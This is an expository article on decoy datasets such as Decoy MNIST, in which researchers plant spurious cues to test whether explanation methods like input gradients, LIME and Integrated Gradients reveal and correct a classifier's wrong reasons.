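# Decoy datasets as tests of whether explanation methods reveal and correct a model's wrong reasons

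## What a decoy dataset is and what it tests

A decoy dataset is an ordinary training set that researchers have altered so that an irrelevant cue reveals the label. In the best-known example, from *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) took MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and put a small grey square in a corner of each image, whose shade depended on the digit. A classifier trained on these images can use either the digit or the shade to predict the label. Their small neural network relied heavily on the shade. It classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of a test set in which the squares had random shades. The same network trained on plain MNIST scored 96% on plain test images. In one error, the network classified a 7 as a 3, and the explanations that Ross and colleagues computed for that image highlighted the grey square.

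The square is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in this data but has no bearing on the task. The researchers added it, so they know in advance one wrong reason the model may have learned. They can then check whether an explanation method shows that reason and whether a correction removes it.

### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the cue

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by splitting the data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the rest. A random split puts the cue in both parts. If Ross and colleagues had kept the shades tied to the digits in the test images too, the network would presumably have scored close to its training accuracy, and nobody would have noticed a problem. The model would have been right for the wrong reasons, meaning that its predictions are correct but rest on a signal irrelevant to the task.

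This also happens with data that nobody has tampered with. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. It was correct on 94% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, not far above chance. A second version, trained after someone had deleted many of the misleading words by hand, did better on the web pages (69.0%) but worse on the held-out posts (88.6%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier.

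To measure a model's reliance on a misleading cue, one needs a cue-randomised test set, in which the cue no longer predicts the label. For a natural confounder (a misleading cue that was already in the data), such a set is laborious to build and never quite isolates the cue. Ribeiro and colleagues had to collect 819 new web pages per class, and web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways besides the word "Posting". With a planted cue, one can rerun the same script with random shades, leaving the rest of each image unchanged, so a drop in accuracy has few other possible causes.

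The 55% accuracy is also well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so the network had not ignored the digits altogether. A model's use of the cue after training, called *adoption* here, comes in degrees. Planting a cue doesn't guarantee its adoption, so researchers have to measure it.

### The explanation methods

Most explanation methods that researchers have run on decoy datasets produce an attribution map, which scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by its contribution to one prediction.

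The simplest score is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature. A large value means that a small change to that feature would move the prediction. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues needed 0.000045 seconds to compute input gradients for a Decoy MNIST image, against 1.54 seconds for LIME, a rival method, so input gradients are fast enough to compute at every step of training. But a gradient measures only how the output changes very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero even though the output depends only on $x$. Similarly, if a grey square has made a network very confident, the gradient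 at the square could be almost zero.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, with baseline 0, this gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still starts from this definition and points out that other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness. Because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline, if the baseline is black, a black decoy cue gets a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

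LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the input with some words deleted or some patches of the image greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. LIME can therefore explain a prediction only in terms of the parts it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and the same limit would apply to a decoy that consisted of a colour tint.

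Convolutional image networks contain stacks of small grids, called feature maps, that record where in the image a pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each map in the last convolutional layer and averages it over the grid, which gives one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps, keeps the positive part, and stretches the result over the image as a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the networks the paper describes. The heat map shows roughly where the evidence is, but not which pixels matter.

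*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which uses concepts chosen by the user instead of a saliency map. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as stripes. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activations on those pictures from its activations on random ones, and the direction perpendicular to the dividing plane represents the concept. The TCAV score of "striped" for zebras is the share of zebra images whose zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. The TCAV score describes a whole class at once, but only for concepts that someone thought to test.

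Influence functions trace a prediction back to training examples instead of input features. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example had been absent. They use the gradients of the loss and its matrix of second derivatives, because retraining without each example would take far too long. In the convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in the prediction, and a negative score means that removing it should raise that confidence. On a decoy dataset, the output would be a list of training images, and a person would still have to notice that the images share a grey square.

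### The ground-truth problem

Nobody knows the true reasons behind an ordinary model's prediction, so nobody can check whether an explanation of it is right. If an attribution map for a photograph of a butterfly highlights the leaf underneath, the model may be using the leaf, or the map may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues met this problem when they tried to evaluate Integrated Gradients. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the model's faults from the attribution method's, or either of these from side effects of altering the input, so they argued from axioms instead.

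Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it reveals the model's reasons. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model does). They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one for a prediction of reoffending. On Decoy MNIST, a faithful map of the misled network highlights a patch of grey and looks absurd, while a map that neatly traces the 7 looks sensible but hides the network's reliance on the patch.

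One way around the problem is to test explanations on models simple enough to read directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, then counted how many of those features each explanation recovered. LIME recovered over 90% of them. This is decent evidence about LIME on small models, but people most want explanations of models they can't read.

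Planting a cue gives researchers a partial answer key for an opaque model. They know one possible reason for its predictions but not the others, so an explanation map that highlights the cue may still be wrong about everything else. Planting the cue also gives them a rationale mask, an annotation that marks which parts of an input should or should not matter, without extra labeling. For Decoy MNIST, the mask is the location of the square. The key is valid only if the model uses the cue. If it doesn't, a map that highlights the square matches the mask perfectly but is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human-provided labels to test faithfulness because such labels record what people think a model *should* do. A decoy mask seems to avoid this objection, but only once someone has shown that the model uses what the mask marks.

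### Detection and correction

Researchers use decoys to test whether an explanation shows the cue (detection) or whether acting on the explanation stops the model from using the cue (correction). Ross and colleagues tested both. Input gradients and LIME picked out the grey square. When the team added an explanation-based regulariser, which penalises gradients inside the mask during training, accuracy on images with randomised squares rose to the level of a network trained on plain MNIST.

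Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, stress the difference between finding a wrong reason and correcting it, because finding one doesn't change the model. On a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, their uncorrected network scored 48% on the test set. Either the gradient penalty or extra copies of the training images with random decoy pixels raised this to 85%. They simulated the human feedback and assumed it marked every irrelevant region correctly, so the 85% is the score with perfect feedback.

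Because the researchers already had the mask, a correction can succeed without anyone having discovered anything from an explanation. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the same explanations would have led a person to a cue they did not know about. Detecting a cue also doesn't guarantee that any available penalty will remove it.

### Where the idea came from

Ribeiro and colleagues planted cues in 2016, though they did not call them decoys. They trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and asked graduate students to work out what was wrong with it. In a second experiment, with simulated users, they added ten artificial features to product reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test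 data. They could then produce pairs of models whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. Decoy MNIST followed in 2017 and also tested whether a model's wrong reasons could be corrected. Later that year, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to learn whether each network had used the caption or the image.

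*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported the best-known natural case. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image benchmark, had a source tag in the corner, and one classifier recognised horses largely by the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was watching his questioners' faces, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

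In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) studied the decoy itself, which earlier work had used as a means to other ends. They observed that the outcome of these evaluations depends on the planted bug, and that hardly anyone had studied how to plant one. They asked for a shared collection of models with verified bugs, and for cues that a model will readily adopt and that could plausibly occur in real data. They also argued for tampering with the training data rather than the model's weights, because damaged weights make the predictions wrong, and ordinary error monitoring catches that without any explanation.

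## How decoys are built and how a model's use of them is verified

### The Decoy MNIST recipe

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The grey squares that Ross and colleagues added for Decoy MNIST measure 4×4 pixels, and each sits in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the shade for a digit $y$ is:

$$\text{shade}(y) = 255 - 25y$$

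A 0 gets a white square (255), a 3 a light grey one ($255 - 75 = 180$), a 7 a darker one ($255 - 175 = 80$), and a 9 an almost black one (30). Each digit has its own shade, so a network could classify every training image correctly from the square alone, which covers 16 of the image's 784 pixels.

In the test images the shades are random, so a 7 may get a square of shade 180, which in training appeared only with 3s. A network that gives the square more weight than the strokes will then answer 3. This is presumably why Ross and colleagues' network classified a 7 as a 3.

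To check that the network had adopted the cue, they also trained the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, on plain MNIST as a control. It scored 98% on the training images and 96% on the test images, compared with 99.6% and 55% on Decoy MNIST. The network is therefore large enough to learn the digits, and its normal gap between training and test accuracy is about two points, so the 45-point gap on Decoy MNIST must come from the squares.

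A rough calculation, for illustration only, gives an idea of how far the network relied on the square. Suppose the test shades come evenly from the ten training shades. A network that used only the square would then be right about 10% of the time. Now suppose the real network follows the square on a share $s$ of the test images and reads the digit on the others, with the 96% accuracy it had on plain MNIST:

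$$0.10\,s + 0.96\,(1 - s) = 0.55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{0.41}{0.86} \approx 0.48$$

On these assumptions, the network follows the square about half the time. A real network combines both kinds of evidence on every image rather than sorting images into two piles. The 96% is also on the high side, since a network that can get the answer from a grey square is under less pressure to learn digits well. If it could read only 80% of digits, $s$ would fall to $0.25/0.70 \approx 0.36$. So the accuracy figure shows that the network used both the square and the digit, but not in what proportion.

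Ross and colleagues say the network relied only partly on the decoy because the decoy rule is not simple and the real task is not complex. To use the decoy, the network has to find a square that moves between corners and tell ten shades of grey apart, whereas the digits are easy to classify. The network would probably have relied more on a simpler cue in a harder task.

### Other ways to plant a cue

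Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe the general recipe as a spurious contamination function, which takes an input $x$, its label $y$ and a cue $c$ and returns an altered input:

$$x' = \mathrm{SCF}(x, y, c)$$

Researchers apply the function to the training set and then train a model on the result in the usual way. The function needs the label because the label determines which inputs it alters and how. The labels stay correct, so the model learns to reach right answers for the wrong reasons. This differs from another common kind of data tampering, in which researchers flip some of the labels and the model learns wrong answers.

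The function can alter almost anything. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses ColorMNIST, a dataset in which each digit class has its own colour. The test set keeps the shapes but inverts the colours. An ordinary convolutional network averaged 0.2% accuracy over thirty runs, where random guessing would score 10%. A score that far below chance means the inverted colours led the network to specific wrong answers. The 0.2% is therefore not directly comparable with the 55% on Decoy MNIST, because a network that uses only the cue would score about 10% when shades are random but 0% when the cue always points to a wrong class.

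A rationale mask can separate Decoy MNIST's grey square from the digit because the square occupies its own pixels. In ColorMNIST, the decoy is the colour of the digit's strokes, so the same pixels carry both the right reason and the wrong one. An attribution map that highlights the strokes therefore can't show whether the network is using their colour or their shape. Rieger and colleagues point out that anyone could remove this bias by converting the images to a single channel, but they used it anyway because they could measure exactly how much a network relied on colour.

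Backgrounds are a more realistic cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used the task of telling birds from dogs. They took the animals from two public photo collections and placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The same architecture reached 94% test accuracy when trained on the ordinary photographs. The irrelevant region is everything outside the animal, which is a much larger area for an explanation to highlight than a 4×4 square.

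In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in only one class, which they call the spurious aligned class. They worked with three tasks: estimating the age category of a child from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They used three cues:

- a small text tag, such as the hospital label "MGH" on the hand X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty category
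- a pair of vertical stripes
- a Gaussian blur applied to the background

Adebayo and colleagues count the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible, since a person looking through the images could easily miss it. Each cue occupies a known region, so each comes with a mask. The tag could also plausibly occur by accident in real data, because hospitals label their X-rays, and if one hospital treats more of the severe cases, its label will predict the diagnosis. The data cannot settle whether such a signal is irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues note that it takes expertise in the subject to judge that a hospital tag is unrelated to the age of a hand.

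Decoys work in tables as well as images. Ross and colleagues made Iris-Cancer by joining two small public datasets, one of iris flower measurements and one of breast tumour measurements. Each of the 100 rows has 4 flower features followed by 30 tumour features, and the species of the flower always matches the diagnosis. Their network averaged 92% accuracy on test rows of the same kind, and 81% when they removed the flower features from those rows.

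In all these examples, researchers add something to the data, but Idahl and colleagues planted a cue by deleting sentences. They started from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and removed every negative sentence that contained the word "movie", leaving the word only in positive ones. They left the other sentences unchanged, so nobody could find the decoy by looking for something odd in a single example. The cue exists only in the statistics of the whole set, which is also how natural confounders arise.

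### What makes a decoy usable

Idahl and colleagues proposed criteria for decoys in text classification, three of which are numbers. They adapted these from Niven and Kao's work on accidental word cues in a dataset of arguments. Let $X$ be a dataset and $X^d$ the part of it that contains the decoy $d$.

*Applicability* is the number of examples that contain the decoy:

$$a_d = |X^d|$$

*Productivity* is the share of those examples that belong to the most common class among them. It measures how much a model gains by using the decoy:

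$$p_d = \frac{\max_{c}\,\bigl|\{x_i \in X^d : y_i = c\}\bigr|}{a_d}$$

*Coverage* is the share of the whole dataset that contains the decoy:

$$c_d = \frac{a_d}{|X|}$$

Suppose that half of 1,000 film reviews are positive and that 60 contain the word "movie", 30 positive and 30 negative. The word's applicability is 60, its coverage is 6% and its productivity is $30/60 = 0.5$. Because the two classes are equally common, a productivity of 0.5 means that the word is useless as a cue. Deleting the 30 negative reviews that contain it leaves 970 reviews, of which 30 contain "movie", all positive. The word is now a perfectly reliable cue, with a productivity of 1, but it is rarer, with coverage down to $30/970 \approx 3.1\%$.

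By the same formulas, each shade in Decoy MNIST has a productivity of 1 and a coverage of roughly 10%, and together the ten shades cover every image. The hospital tag also has a productivity of 1, but it covers only the pre-puberty images.

The other two criteria are harder to quantify. A decoy is *adoptable* if a model will learn it. Idahl and colleagues argue that it must be common enough for the model to learn from, and either more superficial or substantially more productive than the real solution. Adoptability also depends on the model. For instance, a bag-of-words classifier cannot learn a decoy based on a word's position, because it counts words and ignores their order.

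A model may not learn a cue even when the cue is perfectly productive and applies to every image. Ross and colleagues made another dataset of five-by-five images in four colours, where either of two rules separated the classes perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row were three different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network appeared to learn the corner rule every time they retrained it from a new random start. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways ($4 \times 3 \times 2$), while four corners can match in only 4. If somebody had planted the top-row pattern as a decoy in a task that the corners already solved, the network would probably not have learned it.

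The last criterion is that a decoy should be *natural*, meaning that it could occur in real data. Idahl and colleagues argue that results on a natural decoy are more likely to carry over to real problems. They also argue that if people can spot the decoy by reading a few raw examples, they don't need an explanation to find it, so the test is weak evidence about explanations. They criticise an earlier decoy from Rieger and colleagues as unnatural because inserting the word "text" or "video" at a random place in each review left ungrammatical sentences.

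Adoptability and naturalness conflict. A grey square is both easy to learn and artificial-looking because nothing else in the image resembles it. The "movie" decoy is evidence that a model can still adopt a natural cue. Idahl and colleagues report that it covered less than 3.3% of the data. (They call this figure applicability, but by their own definitions it is coverage.) They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on the altered data and tested it on all the test sentences that contained "movie". BERT classified 47.5% of them correctly, which is roughly chance.

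That number is what one would expect if the model relied entirely on the cue. A model that labelled every "movie" sentence positive would be right only on the positive ones, which would be about half of them if the test sentences were balanced. The number isn't directly comparable to the 55% on Decoy MNIST, where chance was 10% and the network still recognized many of the digits.

### Three ways to verify adoption

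A test of explanation methods can't rely on an explanation to prove that the model has adopted the cue. On the five-by-five images, for example, the evidence that the network had learned the corner rule came from input gradients and LIME, the methods being tested. Their agreement is reassuring, but it can't be used to score either method, because nobody had established independently which rule the network used. Researchers have mostly relied on one of three behavioural checks, which use only the model's predictions.

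Idahl and colleagues recommend training one model on the decoy dataset and another on the original, then testing both on the original data, which lacks the decoy cue. The first model should be substantially less accurate if it adopted the cue. Ross and colleagues' comparison of 55% with 96% accuracy uses the same logic, but they randomised the cue instead of leaving it out.

A network trained on Decoy MNIST has never seen a plain MNIST image, which has no square in any corner. If it did badly on plain images, the cause could be either the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Random shades avoid this ambiguity because every test image still has a square of the expected size in an expected place. The drop from 92% to 81% on Iris-Cancer is ambiguous in the same way, since the training data has no rows without flower measurements.

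Overall accuracy can also hide a decoy with low coverage. Suppose a sentiment classifier is right 90% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 47.5% on the 3.3% of sentences that contain "movie". Its accuracy on the whole test set would fall by only $0.033 \times 42.5 \approx 1.4$ points, which is easy to mistake for noise between training runs. Idahl and colleagues could see the effect because they looked at the affected sentences separately. Separating them requires knowing the cue, and whoever builds a decoy dataset knows which cue they planted.

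The second check measures the model's accuracy on the cue alone, with everything else removed. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested a bird-and-dog network on pictures of sky and bamboo forest with no animals in them. It labelled 97% of these as the background's usual class, "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo. A network that had learned nothing about backgrounds would have scored about 50%, so this is strong evidence that it had learned the association. The check also doesn't depend on how well the network recognises animals, whereas the 55% on Decoy MNIST was hard to interpret because it was unclear how well that network recognised digits.

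Testing a network on empty backgrounds measures what it does when it has nothing else to go on. A network could recognise animals perfectly and use the background only when it can't find one. It would still score near 100% on empty backgrounds, even though the background would have no effect on its predictions for photographs of animals. Distinguishing it from a network that relies on the background even when an animal is visible requires images in which the animal and the background suggest different labels, such as a bird in a bamboo forest.

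**The spurious score.** The third check, from the 2022 paper, adds the cue to inputs that lack it and counts how many predictions change to the class that the cue stands for. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model predicts and $j$ for the spurious aligned class. The spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\bigl(f(\mathrm{SCF}(x, y, c)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Suppose a model assigns none of 1,000 untagged X-rays to pre-puberty. With the hospital tag pasted onto all of them, it assigns 900 to pre-puberty, so its spurious score for the tag is 0.90. Every image still contains the real anatomy, so the score measures the tag's effect against competing evidence, which a test with the tag on an empty background cannot do.

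Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the planted cues and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. They needed clear cases of each because their experiments compare explanations of the two kinds of model. Pasting a tag also hides part of the picture, which alone might change some predictions. The normal models provide a check on this, because the effect would also raise the scores of models that never trained on tagged images.

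The thresholds leave out models with scores in between. If the illustrative mixture for Decoy MNIST is roughly right, painting shade 180 onto images that the network did not already classify as a 3 would turn about half of them into 3s. A score of about 0.5 would make the original Decoy MNIST network neither spurious nor normal. Partial reliance may well be common in practice, and it is also harder to explain, because the explanation has to show that two things matter, not just one. Results for models above 0.85 don't necessarily carry over to models with partial reliance.

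The spurious score also measures only what a model does when the tag is present. Every pre-puberty image in the training set had a tag, so a model could learn that an untagged hand is never pre-puberty and then misclassify untagged pre-puberty images. These errors would lower accuracy on clean pre-puberty images but would not affect the spurious score, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

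All three checks describe a model's behaviour over many inputs, but an attribution map explains a single prediction. If a network relies on the square in about half of its images, a map that ignores the square may be right about one image and wrong about the next. The intervention behind the spurious score can test this if it is run on one image at a time, changing only the shade of the square to see whether the prediction changes. It is better to record the class probabilities than only the winning class, because the model's confidence can drop sharply while the predicted class stays the same.

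The results of these checks also depend on the training run. Rieger and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on a version of Decoy MNIST thirty times and got an average test accuracy of 60.1%, plus or minus 5.1 points. Models with the same data and architecture can therefore rely on the decoy to noticeably different degrees. A score verifies decoy use only for the model it was measured on, so someone who downloads the dataset and retrains has to verify it again.

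### Several datasets share the name Decoy MNIST

Researchers have rebuilt Decoy MNIST several times with different cues and tested different networks on it, but papers often report scores as though it were one benchmark. The table gives the test accuracy of an ordinary network before any correction.

| Version | Planted cue | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Grey 4×4 square in one random corner | Fully connected, two hidden layers | 55% |
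| Rieger and colleagues | Grey patch in one random corner | Convolutional | 60.1% |
| Bekkemoen and Langseth | Grey 4×4 squares in all four corners | Bayesian convolutional | 72.5% |
| Heo and colleagues | Colour patch beside the digit, positions swapped at random | Three fully connected layers | 15.1% |

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021), in *Correcting Classification*, kept the formula $255 - 25y$ but put a square in every corner. Their network scored 72.5%, well above the 55% for a single square, although four copies of the cue might be expected to mislead a network more than one copy would. It scored 98.7% when trained and tested without decoys. The architecture and the training changed too, so these scores don't show that extra squares are harmless or which change made the difference. The network had probability distributions in place of fixed weights, and its first round of training on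 the decoy images lasted a single pass through the data.

The version in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) departs much further from the original. It puts the digit in one half of the image and a patch whose colour reveals the label in the other, and swaps the halves at random so that a network can't learn to ignore a fixed position. In the test images, the patch always matches some *other* digit, so a network that used only the patch would score 0%, compared with about 10% in the original version. Heo and colleagues describe their score of 15.1% as only slightly better than random, but random guessing is not quite the right comparison because the patch is always wrong. The network classified roughly one image in seven correctly despite the misleading patch.

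The size of the cue also varies, which affects how to score an explanation. A single 4×4 square covers 2% of an MNIST image, four squares cover 8%, and Heo and colleagues' patch covers half. A meaningless attribution map that spread its weight evenly over the image would therefore put 2%, 8% or 50% of it on the cue. A score of 8% on the decoy is four times the even share in the original single-square version, but equal to the even share in the four-corner version.

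Differences between versions of a decoy dataset affect the scores of correction methods the most. Rieger and colleagues introduced CDEP, an explanation-based regulariser that penalises the contribution of a marked region to the output. On their Decoy MNIST, CDEP raised accuracy to 97.2%, and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 99.0%. On the version by Heo and colleagues, the gradient penalty reached 72.5% and CDEP only 14.5%, slightly worse than no correction. Heo and colleagues say the difference between the datasets probably explains the discrepancy. They didn't run both versions with the same code and network, so this remains a guess, though a reasonable one. Because the two versions share a name, a reader could mistake the discrepancy for an error in one of the papers.

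## Controlled tests of whether explanations point to the planted cue

When a model is known to use a planted cue, researchers can test whether an explanation shows it. Ross and colleagues ran such a test in 2017 with input gradients and LIME. On Decoy MNIST, both methods highlighted the grey square. On Iris-Cancer, the table in which a flower's species reveals a tumour's diagnosis, input gradients were large for the flower features, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

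### A cue that LIME missed

Ross and colleagues trained the network on two thirds of the 100 Iris-Cancer rows, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 350 random splits. Removing the four flower features from the test rows lowered average accuracy from 92% to 81%. Each test set has only about 33 rows, so the drop amounts to three or four extra errors per split, but a drop averaged over 350 splits is unlikely to be noise.

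The fall in accuracy proves that the network's output depends on at least one of the flower features. It doesn't show which one, or how much the flower mattered in any particular row. Since 81% of the predictions were still correct, the tumour features must often have been enough for a correct prediction.

Rows without flower measurements were also unfamiliar to the network, which may have caused some of the errors. But a network that ignored the flower features would have made the same predictions without them, even on unfamiliar rows. Ross and colleagues trained such a network by penalising its use of the flower features, and its accuracy was almost the same with and without them. A LIME explanation of the original network that gives the flower features no weight therefore omits something the network uses.

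LIME missed the planted Iris features even when the researchers varied how it altered the rows of data. They suspect that Iris-Cancer is a pathological case for LIME, which works best when it can hide a few meaningful parts of an input, such as words or patches of an image. A petal length can't be hidden this way. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust LIME on tables of continuous numbers, but only weak evidence against it on images.

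### Scoring a map against a mask

Looking at plots is fine for comparing two methods. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues compared fifteen, using the network they had trained on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. They measured how closely each attribution map resembled a mask of the background with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004 for comparing images. For two small patches $a$ and $b$, in the same place in the two images, it is:

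$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a patch, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that prevent division by zero. The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second factors compare the pattern of light and dark. A program slides a window over both images and averages the scores. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. In this experiment, random noise scored about 0.000003 against the real maps.

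Adebayo and colleagues scored every method against two masks. The strict mask gives full weight to every background pixel and none to the animal. The relaxed mask is the strict mask weighted by the method's own explanation map for the same background without the animal.

On the relaxed mask, all fifteen methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the team concluded that the maps identify the background. On the strict mask, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.063 and VarGrad 0.075. These two had the highest scores on the relaxed mask, 0.89 and 0.98.

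The verdict changes because SSIM depends on how bright a map is as well as where it is bright. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared, as the paper defines it, squares SmoothGrad's result pixel by pixel, which shrinks small values but doesn't change how the pixels rank by strength. Yet SmoothGrad scored 0.63 on the strict mask, ten times as much as SmoothGrad-Squared.

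Suppose SmoothGrad gives every pixel in a patch of sky the value 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the strict mask has the value 1. Both patches are flat, so only the brightness comparison matters:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.20$$

Squaring turns 0.1 into 0.01, and the score drops to about 0.02. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, probably scores lower for the same reason. The problem disappears on the relaxed mask, because a method that produces dim maps is compared with its own dim map.

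Scoring against the strict mask also assumes that a faithful map would highlight the whole background evenly. The network's 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that it uses the background, but not which part it uses. If it distinguishes sky from bamboo by the colour of the top edge, a faithful map would highlight only that edge and score badly.

The relaxed mask makes no such assumption, but methods can score well on it too easily. A high score means a method's map of the background stays roughly the same when an animal appears in front of it. An edge detector, which has no access to the network, could do well for the same reason. Guided Backprop, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, scored 0.82. But Adebayo and colleagues found in the same paper that methods of this type are insensitive to the weights in a network's higher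 layers.

The 2020 scores therefore show that the maps put weight on the background, but not that they did so because the network used it. Showing that requires maps of a network that doesn't use the cue.

### Comparing spurious models with normal ones

Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison in 2022. They used the spurious score to select spurious models, which rely on a tag, a pair of stripes or a background blur, and normal models, which rely on none of them. Let $E_{\text{spu}}$ and $E_{\text{norm}}$ be the explanations of the two kinds of model, $x_c$ an input with the cue, $x_0$ an input without it, $m$ the mask of the cue, and $S$ a measure of similarity. They defined three measures:

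$$\text{Known-signal detection} = S\bigl(E_{\text{spu}}(x_c),\, m\bigr)$$

$$\text{Cause for concern} = S\bigl(E_{\text{spu}}(x_0),\, E_{\text{norm}}(x_0)\bigr)$$

$$\text{False alarm} = S\bigl(E_{\text{norm}}(x_c),\, E_{\text{spu}}(x_c)\bigr)$$

Known-signal detection is the familiar test of whether the map highlights the cue, so a high score is good. A high cause-for-concern score is bad, because it means that the two models' explanations look alike on clean inputs and somebody with only clean inputs would get no warning. A high false alarm score is also bad, because a normal model then looks as though it relies on the cue. Two maps can resemble each other for other reasons, however, so the team added a variant that compares the normal model's map directly with the mask, $S(E_{\text{norm}}(x_c), m)$.

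For attribution maps, $S$ is SSIM. The table gives the results for the tag. In each cell, the first number is known-signal detection, and the second is the score of a normal model's map against the same mask.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
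| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps match the tag almost as well when the model ignores it as when the model relies on it, and on dog breeds the input gradient matches it better when the model ignores it. The first numbers alone therefore don't show that the methods detect the model's reliance on the tag, or that Guided Backprop, which scores highest, detects it best. Only the difference between the two numbers can be due to that reliance. On hand X-rays the difference is between 0.09 and 0.21, well outside the standard errors, but on dog breeds it is at most 0.07. For example, Integrated Gradients has a known-signal score of 0.79 on dog breeds, but it scores 0.77 when the model ignores the tag.

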